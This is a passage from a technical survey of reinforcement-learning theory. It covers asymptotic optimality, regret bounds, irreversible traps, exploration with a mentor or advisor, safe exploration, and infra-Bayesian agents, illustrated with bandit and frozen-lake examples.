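The proof itself takes a different route. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own future observations become accurate in the long run, whatever policy it follows. Any environment that keeps some posterior probability is drawn again and again, so if it were wrong about what its own policy leads to, those predictions would keep failing. Let μ be the true environment, ρ the one drawn, and V_ρ(π_μ) the value in ρ of the policy that is optimal in μ. Late enough, and with high probability,

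V_μ(π_μ) ≈ V_ρ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) ≈ V_μ(π_ρ).

The two approximations hold because μ and ρ agree on the consequences of both policies, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even if the agent never identifies that environment.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too early

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its expected discounted reward, averaged over the posterior, rather than committing to one environment drawn at random. Laurent Orseau proved in 2013 that such an agent is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. He called the reason the "good enough effect".

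In Leike's version of the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other sends the agent down a corridor without rewards before returning it to its starting point. The corridor is long enough that the value of entering it at step t is at most 1/t. Suppose the agent gives this environment, which is the true one, a prior probability of 0.2. Because the environment is deterministic, observations never lower that probability, so the agent always expects a value of at least 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 from the safe action. If it kept entering the corridor, its estimates of the value of entering would become accurate and fall below 0.1. Entering would then no longer be optimal, so after some step t₀ the agent never enters again.

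The class also contains an environment that is identical up to t₀, after which the untried action leads to a reward of 1 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent has the same history there and behaves the same way, so it loses 1/2 in value forever. A Thompson sampling agent would eventually draw an environment in which the corridor has opened, and would then take the untried action.

The failure depends on the class of environments. Leike cites a result by Hutter that a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in the class of finite ergodic MDPs if the effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an MDP to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, and these become a negligible fraction of the horizon as it grows. If the horizon stays bounded, a bad prior can keep the agent following a poor policy forever. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*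 gives a related result for learnable countable classes, in which the agent's policy may change with γ. If every environment has positive prior probability, the regret of the Bayes-optimal policies tends to zero in each environment as γ tends to 1.

Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a bandit has a safe arm with a reward slightly below 1 and n other arms, of which one has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. If n = 1,000 and the safe arm's reward is 0.999, an agent that always pulls the safe arm has a regret of 1 after 1,000 steps. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step tries about 500 zero-reward arms on average before it finds the best one. The loss is even larger if the agent keeps each hypothesis for a whole effective horizon.

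### Asymptotic optimality without low regret

In Environment 1 of the smallest unlearnable class, starting with b gives a reward of 0 forever instead of 1, so an agent that starts with b has a regret of T after T steps. But no policy can get any reward after that first action, so from the second step on, V*(h_t) and the agent's own value are both 0. Their difference is therefore 0, and the agent is asymptotically optimal.

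Thompson sampling runs into the same problem. If the agent considers this environment and its mirror image equally likely, it starts with the wrong action half the time and has linear expected regret, even though the theorem about its asymptotic optimality holds. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best continuation of its own history, and regret compares it with a policy that started well. (The first comparison even pushes an agent to try possible traps, since one of them might contain a reward.)

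Leike and colleagues therefore add an assumption called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if

sup over π of | E^{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The first expectation is over histories produced by the optimal policy π*, and the second is over histories produced by π. The supremum gives the worst case over all policies π. Even after t − 1 steps of the most damaging policy, an agent that switches to optimal play must be able to get almost the value it would have had by playing optimally from the start. In the example with a and b, the difference stays at 1, so the assumption fails.

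Ryabko and Hutter use "recoverable" differently, to mean that after any history some policy still attains the best upper limit of the average reward. This is enough for an agent to come close to the best average infinitely often, but not enough for it to stay close.

### What the discount function has to do with it

Whether an environment is recoverable in the sense of Leike and colleagues depends on the discount function as well as the environment. In the two-state example, the reward is 0 in Low and 1 in High, moving succeeds with probability 0.1, and the worst policy leaves the agent in Low. If γ_t = 0.99^t, the optimal value from Low is 0.908 at every step, compared with 1 from High, so the environment is not recoverable. If γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows, so the average of ten steps needed to return to High matters less over time. The difference between the two optimal values falls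 to about 0.05 after 10,000 steps and 0.005 after a million.

The second theorem of Leike and colleagues states that if an environment is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, then its regret grows more slowly than T. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The theorem makes three assumptions about the discount function:

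- Every step has a positive weight. An agent has no reason to avoid losses on steps with a weight of zero.
- The weights never increase. Otherwise the agent might accept large losses on steps with little weight.
- H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

The table compares three discount functions, with ε = 0.01. Its last column refers to finite weakly communicating environments, including ones with hidden states.

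| Weight of step t | Horizon at t = 10,000 | Horizon at t = 1,000,000 | Meets the three assumptions? | Makes all of these environments recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 459 | 459 | yes | no |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 940 | 9,200 | yes | yes |
| 1/t² | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | no | yes |

Only the second of these three is suitable for the theorem in general. Geometric discounting, the usual choice in practice, satisfies all three conditions but rules out many harmless environments.

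Without recoverability, even a policy that is optimal for discounted reward can have linear regret. Suppose the first action decides between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 1/2 forever. With γ_t = 0.9^t, the first option has a normalized value of 0.65 and the second has 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses the first. Over 10,000 steps, it earns 10 instead of 5,000.

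The converse of the theorem is false. In a bandit where one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, an agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of just 20 after a million steps. But under geometric discounting, each of these pulls lowers the agent's value by at least 1 − γ, and the pulls never stop, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

### Why the theorem gives no rate

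To get from discounted value to regret, the proof uses the step t₀ after which the agent's expected discounted reward never falls more than ε short of any competitor's. The regret after T steps is then at most

t₀ + ε·(T − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_T(ε).

The first and last terms of the bound, divided by T, go to zero as T grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small. But the theorem guarantees only that t₀ exists and gives no bound on its size. With the table's middle discount function, ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000, the regret bound is about 20,000 if t₀ is 1,000 and about 514,000 if t₀ is 500,000. If t₀ is above a million, the theorem gives no guarantee for this T.

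No proof can give a sublinear regret rate that holds for the whole class. Suppose again that an agent predicts bits, and take the class of all sequences with finitely many ones. This class is countable, all its members are computable, and all are recoverable because predictions don't change the sequence. For every T, the first T bits can be any of 2^T strings. Averaged over these strings, every policy gets half its predictions wrong, so its regret is at least T/2 on at least one of them. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret on each sequence, but at any given time the class contains sequences on which it has done no better than random guessing.

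A bound on how fast regret grows requires more structure. Leike and colleagues cite an Õ(T^(2/3)) regret bound for agents that have a countable list of ways to summarize histories as states, provided the states form a weakly communicating MDP.

### Finite environments with hidden states

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) lies between an MDP and an arbitrary environment in generality. Its states change as in an MDP, but the agent sees only observations that depend on them. For example, a robot in a building with many identical corridors may not be able to work out where it is from its current observation alone. Its earlier observations also contain information about its location, so its best action may depend on the whole history. A finite POMDP is communicating if, for any two hidden states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1.

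*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of finite communicating POMDPs is learnable because no short mistake in such an environment loses too much reward. For a countable class, it is enough to prove learnability for every finite subset.

The agent first needs a substitute for a reset. If it acts at random for a random number of steps, the probabilities of the hidden states become almost independent of where it started, because every state can be reached from every other. For a finite class of hypotheses, a single maximum number of steps is large enough for all of them. Starting from an unknown state doesn't lower the best long-run average reward. The agent can act as if it were in a particular state, watch its rewards, and repeat the random actions if the rewards are lower than expected.

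For each hypothesis, the agent then picks a policy that would earn nearly the best average reward after such a reset if the hypothesis were true. It tests each policy in many long blocks, with a reset before each block, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. One of these policies was picked for the true hypothesis, so with high probability the policy it keeps is nearly as good as the best possible policy.

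The number of test steps depends on the class and the desired accuracy, but not on γ. As γ tends to 1, the tests' share of the total weight tends to zero, so the agent can use increasingly accurate tests and its regret also tends to zero.

The tests can be very long even for a small POMDP. Suppose a door opens only after the correct sequence of 20 left or right turns of a dial, and a wrong turn resets the lock. If the agent can see how many turns it has got right, it finds the sequence in at most 230 steps. If it sees nothing until the door opens, it has to search about a million possible sequences, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps on average.

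## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are permanent

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal even where mistakes are permanent, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it could still do given its history so far. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, if the true environment meets one condition, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

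Suppose that at each step a delivery robot can take a road or cross a frozen lake. The road always gives a reward of 0.5. A crossing gives a reward of 1, but with probability 0.01 the ice breaks and the robot gets 0 from then on. For γ = 0.9999 (a lifespan of about 10,000 steps), always taking the road has a value of 0.5 and always crossing has a value of 0.0098, so the robot should never cross, but it doesn't know that.

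### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues call their condition the No Heaven Assumption. It requires that, with probability 1, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever. The robot's environment satisfies this assumption because no policy there has a value above 0.5.

Suppose the robot has crossed n times without an accident and never crosses again. Consider a second environment that is identical up to crossing number n + 1, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the guarantee covers it. The robot has the same history in both environments and behaves the same way, so in the second it keeps earning 1/2 on the road when it could earn 1 by crossing once more. That contradicts the guarantee, so the robot has to cross again, whatever n is. Its chance of surviving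 n crossings is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for n = 100 and 0.004% for n = 1,000.

The assumption matters because an agent whose value is already close to 1 loses almost nothing by ignoring what it hasn't tried.

The theorem covers any event that the agent can keep trying to cause. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognizable situation keeps recurring, and following a fixed computable policy for k steps from there causes the event with at least some fixed positive probability. By the argument above, the agent follows that policy infinitely often, so the event happens with probability 1. Every event therefore either happens or stops being accessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call this loss of access incapacitation.

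This version applies to agents whose value converges to the optimum with probability 1. For agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time, the paper gives a slightly weaker result, in which the dangerous situation has to recur at a positive fraction of all steps.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem does not specify when the robot will sink. Suppose the robot crosses with probability 1/t at step t. This schedule is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but the robot still crosses infinitely often. It will sink eventually, yet it has an 87% chance of still being on the road after a million steps.

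"Incapacitated" is also a stronger word than the definition supports. If the ice thickens so that the nth crossing is fatal with probability 0.01/n², the robot can cross infinitely often and still have a 98% chance of never sinking. Destruction then becomes inaccessible in the technical sense, even though the robot has lost none of its abilities. The same is true if the robot's owner fences off the lake. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to do so.

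Finally, the proof requires the guarantee to cover environments where an action that has gone badly n times leads to paradise on the next attempt. An agent that rules out such environments beforehand doesn't have to keep trying the action. The theorem is best read as an argument against requiring asymptotic optimality over so large a class of environments, and it leaves open what to require instead.

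### Settling for the best gamble

One option is to require only Bayes-optimality, the highest expected reward given the agent's prior, instead of vanishing regret. A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring, which looked like a defect in the previous section but seems more sensible when mistakes are permanent.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other either starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on, or never does. At the start, trying the second action is worth the lost reward. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the second action never giving that reward, and stops trying it.

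Whether a Bayes-optimal robot crosses the ice depends on its prior. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that the ice is perfectly safe and that each crossing is fatal with probability 0.01. For γ = 0.9999, it should cross if it gives safe ice a probability above 0.495, and otherwise stay on the road. If the ice is thin and the robot starts at 0.6, it crosses at every step and grows more confident with each crossing it survives. After 100 safe crossings it gives safe ice a probability of 0.80, but on average it sinks on the hundredth crossing. If the ice is safe and the robot starts at 0.4, it never crosses and loses 1/2 at every step. The robot is Bayes-optimal in both cases. A designer who chooses Bayes-optimality as the standard therefore has to get the prior right, because evidence to correct it may come too late or may never come.

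Kosoy regards Bayes-optimality as the only obvious requirement when a prior contains traps, but objects that agents can't compute it. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, even when both are finite. The straightforward method considers every way the agent's beliefs could develop. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 steps.

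Posterior sampling takes much less computation because it solves one hypothesis at a time, but it is a poor substitute here. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to the ice being safe. The Bayes-optimal policy is to stay on the road. A posterior sampler that draws a new hypothesis every 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of drawing "safe ice" at least once in 10,000 steps, and it then crosses 1,000 times in a row. Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 are even worse, since they cross for as long as safe ice remains plausible. They rely on low rewards to correct their mistakes, but a robot that has fallen through the ice cannot recover.

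### Learning about danger from a distance

Some priors with traps are still learnable. If a thermometer on the shore reads −15 °C when the ice is safe and −2 °C when it is thin, the robot can find out which hypothesis is true without stepping on the lake. Kosoy argues that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so she proposes looking for special kinds of prior for which the check is feasible.

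Her main candidate is the "expanding safety envelope". Every hypothesis comes with a list of state–action pairs. All pairs on the list must be safe if the hypothesis is true, meaning that they don't lower the long-run value, and the list must include a long-term optimal action for every state. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses at random among the actions that are on the lists of all remaining hypotheses.
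2. It eventually settles into some set of states and learns what these actions do there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that this contradicts. Fewer lists remain, so more actions may now be on all of them.
4. It repeats the process with the larger set of actions. If it reaches a state where no action is on every list, the method has failed.

In the example, taking the road and reading the thermometer are on both lists, but crossing is only on the list for safe ice. Once the robot has ruled out thin ice, it can cross. A computer can check in polynomial time whether the procedure succeeds for a given prior.

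Kosoy hasn't derived a regret bound for this method, and leaves open how to find the most probable part of a prior for which it works. She summarizes the approach as optimism about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that would take a large loss to resolve. She also wants to apply it to "quasi-traps", mistakes that the agent can undo only with a large loss, because they account for most of the size of the usual bounds, which depend on the diameter or the bias span.

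The designer has to supply the lists, and the method is only as safe as they are. If the thermometer hangs over a warm drain and its readings are unrelated to the ice, the robot may conclude that the lake is safe and cross at every step. The chance that it has sunk passes one half at the 69th crossing.

### Delegating to an advisor

A second approach is to give the agent an advisor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act or delegate the step to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state. The agent knows the reward of each state and has N hypotheses, each describing the transition probabilities of an MDP and the advisor's policy.

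The advisor must be "ε-sane". In every state, it never takes an action that lowers the long-run value, and it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε. The first requirement rules out even small losses. Crossing thin ice once lowers the robot's long-run value only from 0.5 to 0.495, but a sane advisor never does it. The second requirement is weak because ε can be small, such as 0.01. In a bandit, where no mistake is permanent, an advisor that picks arms at random is sane. Always delegating to it would give constant regret per step, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

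It does so with a cautious form of posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis every m steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, even a very improbable hypothesis could force it to delegate.

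For γ close enough to 1, the regret averaged over the hypotheses is at most a constant times

ηN + b/m + √((1 − γ)·m·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·m·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η²,

where b is a quantity closely related to the bias span. The first term allows for the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis. The second is the cost of changing policy between intervals, the third is the cost of acting on wrong hypotheses, and the fourth comes from delegating. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

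The number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that means 10 delegations in a lifespan of 10,000 steps and 100 in a lifespan of 100 million. The number is so small because every delegation is informative. The agent delegates when it is unsure what the advisor would do, and then it watches. Each delegation removes uncertainty of at least the order of ηε on average, and the agent starts with only ln N. (With a probability that itself shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), the agent drops the truth and the limit doesn't apply.)

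In the ice example, the robot can learn that the ice is thin without anyone stepping on it, by observing that the advisor never crosses. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, η is 0.1, and the advisor would cross 10% of the time if the ice were safe. Whenever the robot samples the "safe ice" hypothesis, it wants to cross, but the advisor would never cross under the other hypothesis, so the robot delegates the choice to the advisor. After the advisor has chosen the road 21 times, the probability of safe ice is below η and the robot drops that hypothesis.

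If the advisor is careless, the same reasoning leads to the robot's death. Suppose the advisor occasionally crosses thin ice, which holds 99% of the time. The robot assumes that its advisor never crosses thin ice, so after seeing one successful crossing, it rules out the hypothesis that the ice is thin. It then crosses at every step until it falls through. The designer therefore mainly has to choose the right advisor, and one who takes small risks of death is unsuitable, however competent otherwise. The designer also chooses the threshold η. Lowering it makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but increases the number of delegations.

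The constants are large here as well. With N = 10, A = 2, ε = 0.1, b = 2 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound for a single hypothesis drops below 1 only at a lifespan of 83 million steps. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because η and m depend on it.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In the real world, an agent rarely sees the same state twice and rarely has a finite list of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) rely instead on similarity between situations. They describe each situation by n numbers and assume "local generalization", meaning that if the agent uses the action that a mentor chose in a similar situation, its risk of catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The agent never observes the risk itself and learns only from the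 mentor's answers. It aims to maximize the probability that no catastrophe ever happens, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

The paper's first theorem shows that if an agent asks for help at a vanishing share of steps, its probability of catastrophe tends to 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections, and there it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

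Asking the mentor for help is enough if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without danger. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension and the environment draws states from a distribution that isn't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that the policies in a class can label in every possible way. The other is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an opponent to choose the states. In either case, the added probability of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

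The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether the same is possible in MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets, where the agent also has to earn reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it is. Their algorithm predicts the mentor's action, then looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is within a distance r of the current one, the agent acts on its prediction. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

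The rates follow from a short calculation, shown here for n = 1, L = 1 and 100 million steps, without constants and logarithms. About a million spot checks bring the number of wrong predictions down to 100. The distance r is 1/10,000, so each wrong prediction adds a risk of at most 1/10,000, and all of them together add 1%. A mistake can cost the agent everything it would have earned afterwards, up to 100 million, so the expected loss is a million, or 0.01 per step. This is why the total risk must tend to zero and not just the average risk per step. In general, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which gets close to T very quickly as n increases:

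| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Growth | Share of steps at T = 1,000,000 | T at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear for large n and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Much of the difficulty is that the agent has to ask questions throughout an n-dimensional space. The researchers suggest that data collected beforehand could help.

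The next table compares this result with Kosoy's, taking T = 1/(1 − γ) for the latter.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | finitely many | may be infinitely many |
| Agent knows | N hypotheses and the rewards | a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and distances between states |
| Helper | never takes a trap action, sometimes takes the best one | follows a fixed policy, good or bad |
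| Benchmark | optimal policy | helper's policy |
| Total regret | T^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Requests for help | T^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Plaut and colleagues also state that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states. However, the theorem in her 2019 paper includes the number of hypotheses and doesn't explicitly include the number of states.

The difference in benchmarks matters if the mentor crosses thin ice every day. Such a mentor violates Kosoy's assumption but not those of Plaut and colleagues, whose agent can cross along with the mentor, fall through at about the same time, and incur no regret.

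With a good mentor, the main weakness is how the agent measures similarity. Suppose a robot describes ice only by its thickness, and the mentor has approved a crossing at 12 cm. One morning the ice is again 12 cm thick, but a crack makes crossing fatal with probability 0.01. The mentor would take the road. The robot computes a distance of zero between the two mornings, so it crosses without asking. No value of L satisfies local generalization here, and after 100 such mornings the robot has a 37% chance of having survived. A designer can reduce r to make the agent ask more often, but that doesn't help when the description leaves out the relevant difference. Plaut and colleagues call reliably detecting unfamiliar situations a major open problem in its own right.

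### A mentor in arbitrary environments

Cohen and colleagues propose their own remedy for the class of all computable environments, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor and otherwise acts Bayes-optimally. The more Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by handing over control for a while, the more likely it is to do so. Because its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. If its effective horizon stays bounded, its value in the limit is at least the mentor's.

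That comparison is weaker than a regret bound because it starts from wherever Mentee's own history has led. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still enter a trap because it has generalized badly, and the mentor would do no better from inside the trap.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Because the mentor knew where every trap was, the test shows how much a safe but aimless mentor can contribute, but not how well Mentee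 performs with a mentor who sometimes misses a trap.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

A third approach needs no helper and instead restricts where the agent may go. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that most physical systems would break before an ordinary algorithm had explored them properly. It defines safety as keeping the ability to return. The agent considers only policies guaranteed to be safe in this sense and prefers those that explore more. In experiments that included a Martian terrain, this method explored better than classical methods.

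*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) spells out the conditions. The agent begins with a set of states that it knows to be safe, and adds a new state only if

- what it knows about the states in the set is enough to classify the new one as safe,
- it can reach the new state from the set, and
- it can get back from there through safe states, possibly by a long route.

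Suppose a rover can drive down a ledge but not up it. The ground below may be safe, but the rover stays away until it has established that a safe path leads back to the top. To judge whether ground it hasn't visited is safe, the rover uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at one point from measurements at nearby points. This requires safety to change gradually from place to place. The rover must also know in advance which state each action leads to.

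If the best rewards lie beyond a harmless but irreversible transition, the restriction prevents the agent from ever collecting them, and its regret against the unrestricted optimum is linear. In the weakly communicating example, every action in the Start state leaves it permanently, so a strict rule would forbid them all. Plaut and colleagues (2024) note that neither of these two methods comes with a regret bound.

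A method that assumes each action has one known outcome handles the frozen lake badly. If the designer enters "crossing leads to the far shore", which is true 99 times out of 100, the robot treats the lake as a place it can always return from and crosses freely until it sinks. A designer who allows for chance has to decide how likely a safe return must be. A minimum of 95% per trip would still allow the crossing, and after 100 trips the robot would probably have sunk. To keep the total risk over 10,000 trips below 1%, the designer must limit the risk per trip to one in a million. The robot can't establish by trial that the risk is this low, because it would need about three million crossings without an accident to be 95% sure.

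## How regret is defined and bounded for infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesian agents use hypotheses that constrain the environment without fully describing it. Instead of entering "crossing leads to the far shore" into the robot's model, which is too strong, a designer can enter "a crossing succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95". This can be true even if the ice changes unpredictably from day to day. Kosoy and her collaborators have developed the theory since 2020, largely to avoid assuming realizability, which requires the agent's class to contain a full description of the environment. An infra-Bayesian agent's class only has to contain constraints that the environment satisfies. In exchange, the regret bound uses a less demanding benchmark.

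### Hypotheses that leave something open

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to its members. The credal set for the crossing contains every distribution under which the crossing succeeds with probability between 0.95 and 1.

In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. When the agent takes action a, an imaginary opponent called nature picks any distribution in M(a), and the outcome follows that distribution. Nature's choice may change at every step and may depend on the agent's policy and on everything that has happened so far. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes this opponent mainly as a metaphor for whatever is hard or impossible to model. If every credal set has only one member, the hypothesis is an ordinary bandit.

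An agent that trusts M judges each action by its worst expected reward,

f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)],

where o is the outcome. The highest of these values, max f_M, is the maximin value of the hypothesis. Suppose that the road pays 0.5, a successful crossing pays 1, and a failed one pays 0 but someone always rescues the robot. Crossing then guarantees 0.95, which is the maximin value. If the hypothesis promised a success rate of only 0.3, the robot would take the road and the maximin value would be 0.5.

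### Regret against the maximin value

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a policy π under a hypothesis M as

Regret(π, M, T) = max over θ of ( T·max f_M − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] ).

Here θ ranges over all environments consistent with M, meaning that after any history and any action a, the outcome follows some distribution in M(a). This regret is never negative, because in at least one of these environments the expected reward of each action a is always f_M(a).

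The usual benchmark in environments that react to the agent is the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because an earlier result shows that in some tasks with credal sets, regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. The maximin benchmark is less demanding, so this result does not apply to it.

An environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once, and the agent then has a guarantee under each. Suppose M₁ requires the first arm of a bandit to have an average reward of at least 0.6 and doesn't constrain the second arm, while M₂ requires the second arm to have an average reward of at least 0.7 and doesn't constrain the first. Their maximin values are 0.6 and 0.7. If both hypotheses are true and the agent's regret over 10,000 steps is at most 200 under each, its total reward must be at least 5,800 under M₁ and at least 6,800 under M₂. Meeting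 the second requirement also meets the first, so low regret under both hypotheses requires an average reward of at least about 0.7 per step.

Even if the first arm actually pays 0.9, the agent can stay with a second arm that pays 0.7 and have no regret under either hypothesis. Ruling this out would require a third hypothesis in the class that guarantees a higher payoff from the first arm.

An agent can also have no regret while getting less reward than two true hypotheses together guarantee. Suppose a risky arm has outcomes A, B and C, of which only C gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and a safe arm always gives 0.2. Under one hypothesis, A has a probability of at most 0.3, and under the other, B does. Together they guarantee an expected reward of at least 0.4 on the risky arm, but under either one alone, C can have probability zero. The maximin value under each hypothesis is therefore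 0.2, and an agent that always plays the safe arm has no regret. The designer has to add the combined hypothesis to the class to get the better guarantee.

### Which classes an agent can learn

Learnability means the same as in the classical theory, with the new regret in place of the old.

An infra-bandit is a hypothesis whose credal sets depend only on the action just taken. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, every class of infra-bandits is learnable. As with ordinary bandits, the agent can mostly take the action with the best average reward so far, as long as it never stops trying the others.

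Nature knows this policy and can give high rewards early to do more damage later. Suppose the first arm guarantees 0.6 per step, and nature lets the second arm yield 0.9 per step for 1,000 steps and then nothing. The agent keeps playing the second arm until its average reward falls to 0.6, which takes another 500 steps. By then it has earned 900 in 1,500 steps, or 0.6 per step, so the high early rewards have offset the later losses relative to the first arm's guarantee.

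The proof generalizes this calculation. Let v be the highest reward that any arm guarantees. The agent keeps trying that arm, so its average reward there ends up at v or higher, apart from chance errors that shrink over time. The agent abandons any other arm whose average falls below this. Every arm it has used for a substantial share of its life therefore averages at least about v, and so does its reward over its whole life.

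An agent with few arms doesn't need a new algorithm. The best fixed arm in hindsight earns at least the maximin value in expectation, so a classical adversarial bandit algorithm, whose regret over T rounds with A arms grows like √(AT), has no more regret against the maximin value than against the best fixed arm. Credal sets become useful when there are too many arms to try or when actions have lasting effects.

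Modeling lasting effects requires states. A finite infra-POMDP replaces each distribution over the next state in a finite POMDP with a credal set. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a theorem by Kosoy that every class of finite communicating infra-POMDPs is learnable. "Communicating" is a stronger condition here than in an ordinary POMDP, because the agent must have a route from any state to any other that works whatever nature does within the credal sets.

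The condition has to hold against nature because the agent must be able to undo its mistakes. Suppose there are two states, High with reward 1 per step and Low with reward 0. In High, one button keeps the agent there and another moves it to Low, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If each attempt to leave Low succeeds with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1, a wrong guess loses at most 20 steps of reward on average. If the range is from 0 to 0.1, nature can keep the agent in Low forever. An agent that knew the buttons would still get 1 per step, so the maximin value is 1 and a wrong first guess loses all later reward. The two possible button arrangements then form a class that no agent can learn, like the smallest unlearnable class of ordinary environments.

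In the second case, the true environment might let the agent out of Low a tenth of the time. The guarantee still fails, because the hypothesis also allows environments where the agent never gets out. The agent's hypotheses must therefore be specific enough to rule out traps, even when the environment is known to have none.

### A bound for infinitely many arms

Kosoy uses traffic lights to show where credal sets are useful. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day, an algorithm sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. How the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights, so the hypotheses do not specify it.

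Suppose the leisure trips average 0.6 and the cross traffic 0.3, where 1 is a full road. Each light has a 60-second cycle, and neither phase can be shorter than 10 seconds. An algorithm given the two averages would set every phase to 30 seconds. The total waiting time, measured in seconds times the share of a full road, would then be 9 however the trips are split between destinations. If everyone always went to the beach, lights timed for that would reduce it to 6.25. The regret doesn't include this difference, because no hypothesis includes a preference for the beach.

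Kosoy's bound applies to hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the expected outcome. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the expected total of beach and cinema trips, and another fixes the expected cross traffic. The equations depend linearly on a vector of unknown parameters, and they can depend on the chosen arm through any continuous function the agent knows. Let Z be the dimension of the parameter vector and W the number of independent equations. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite.

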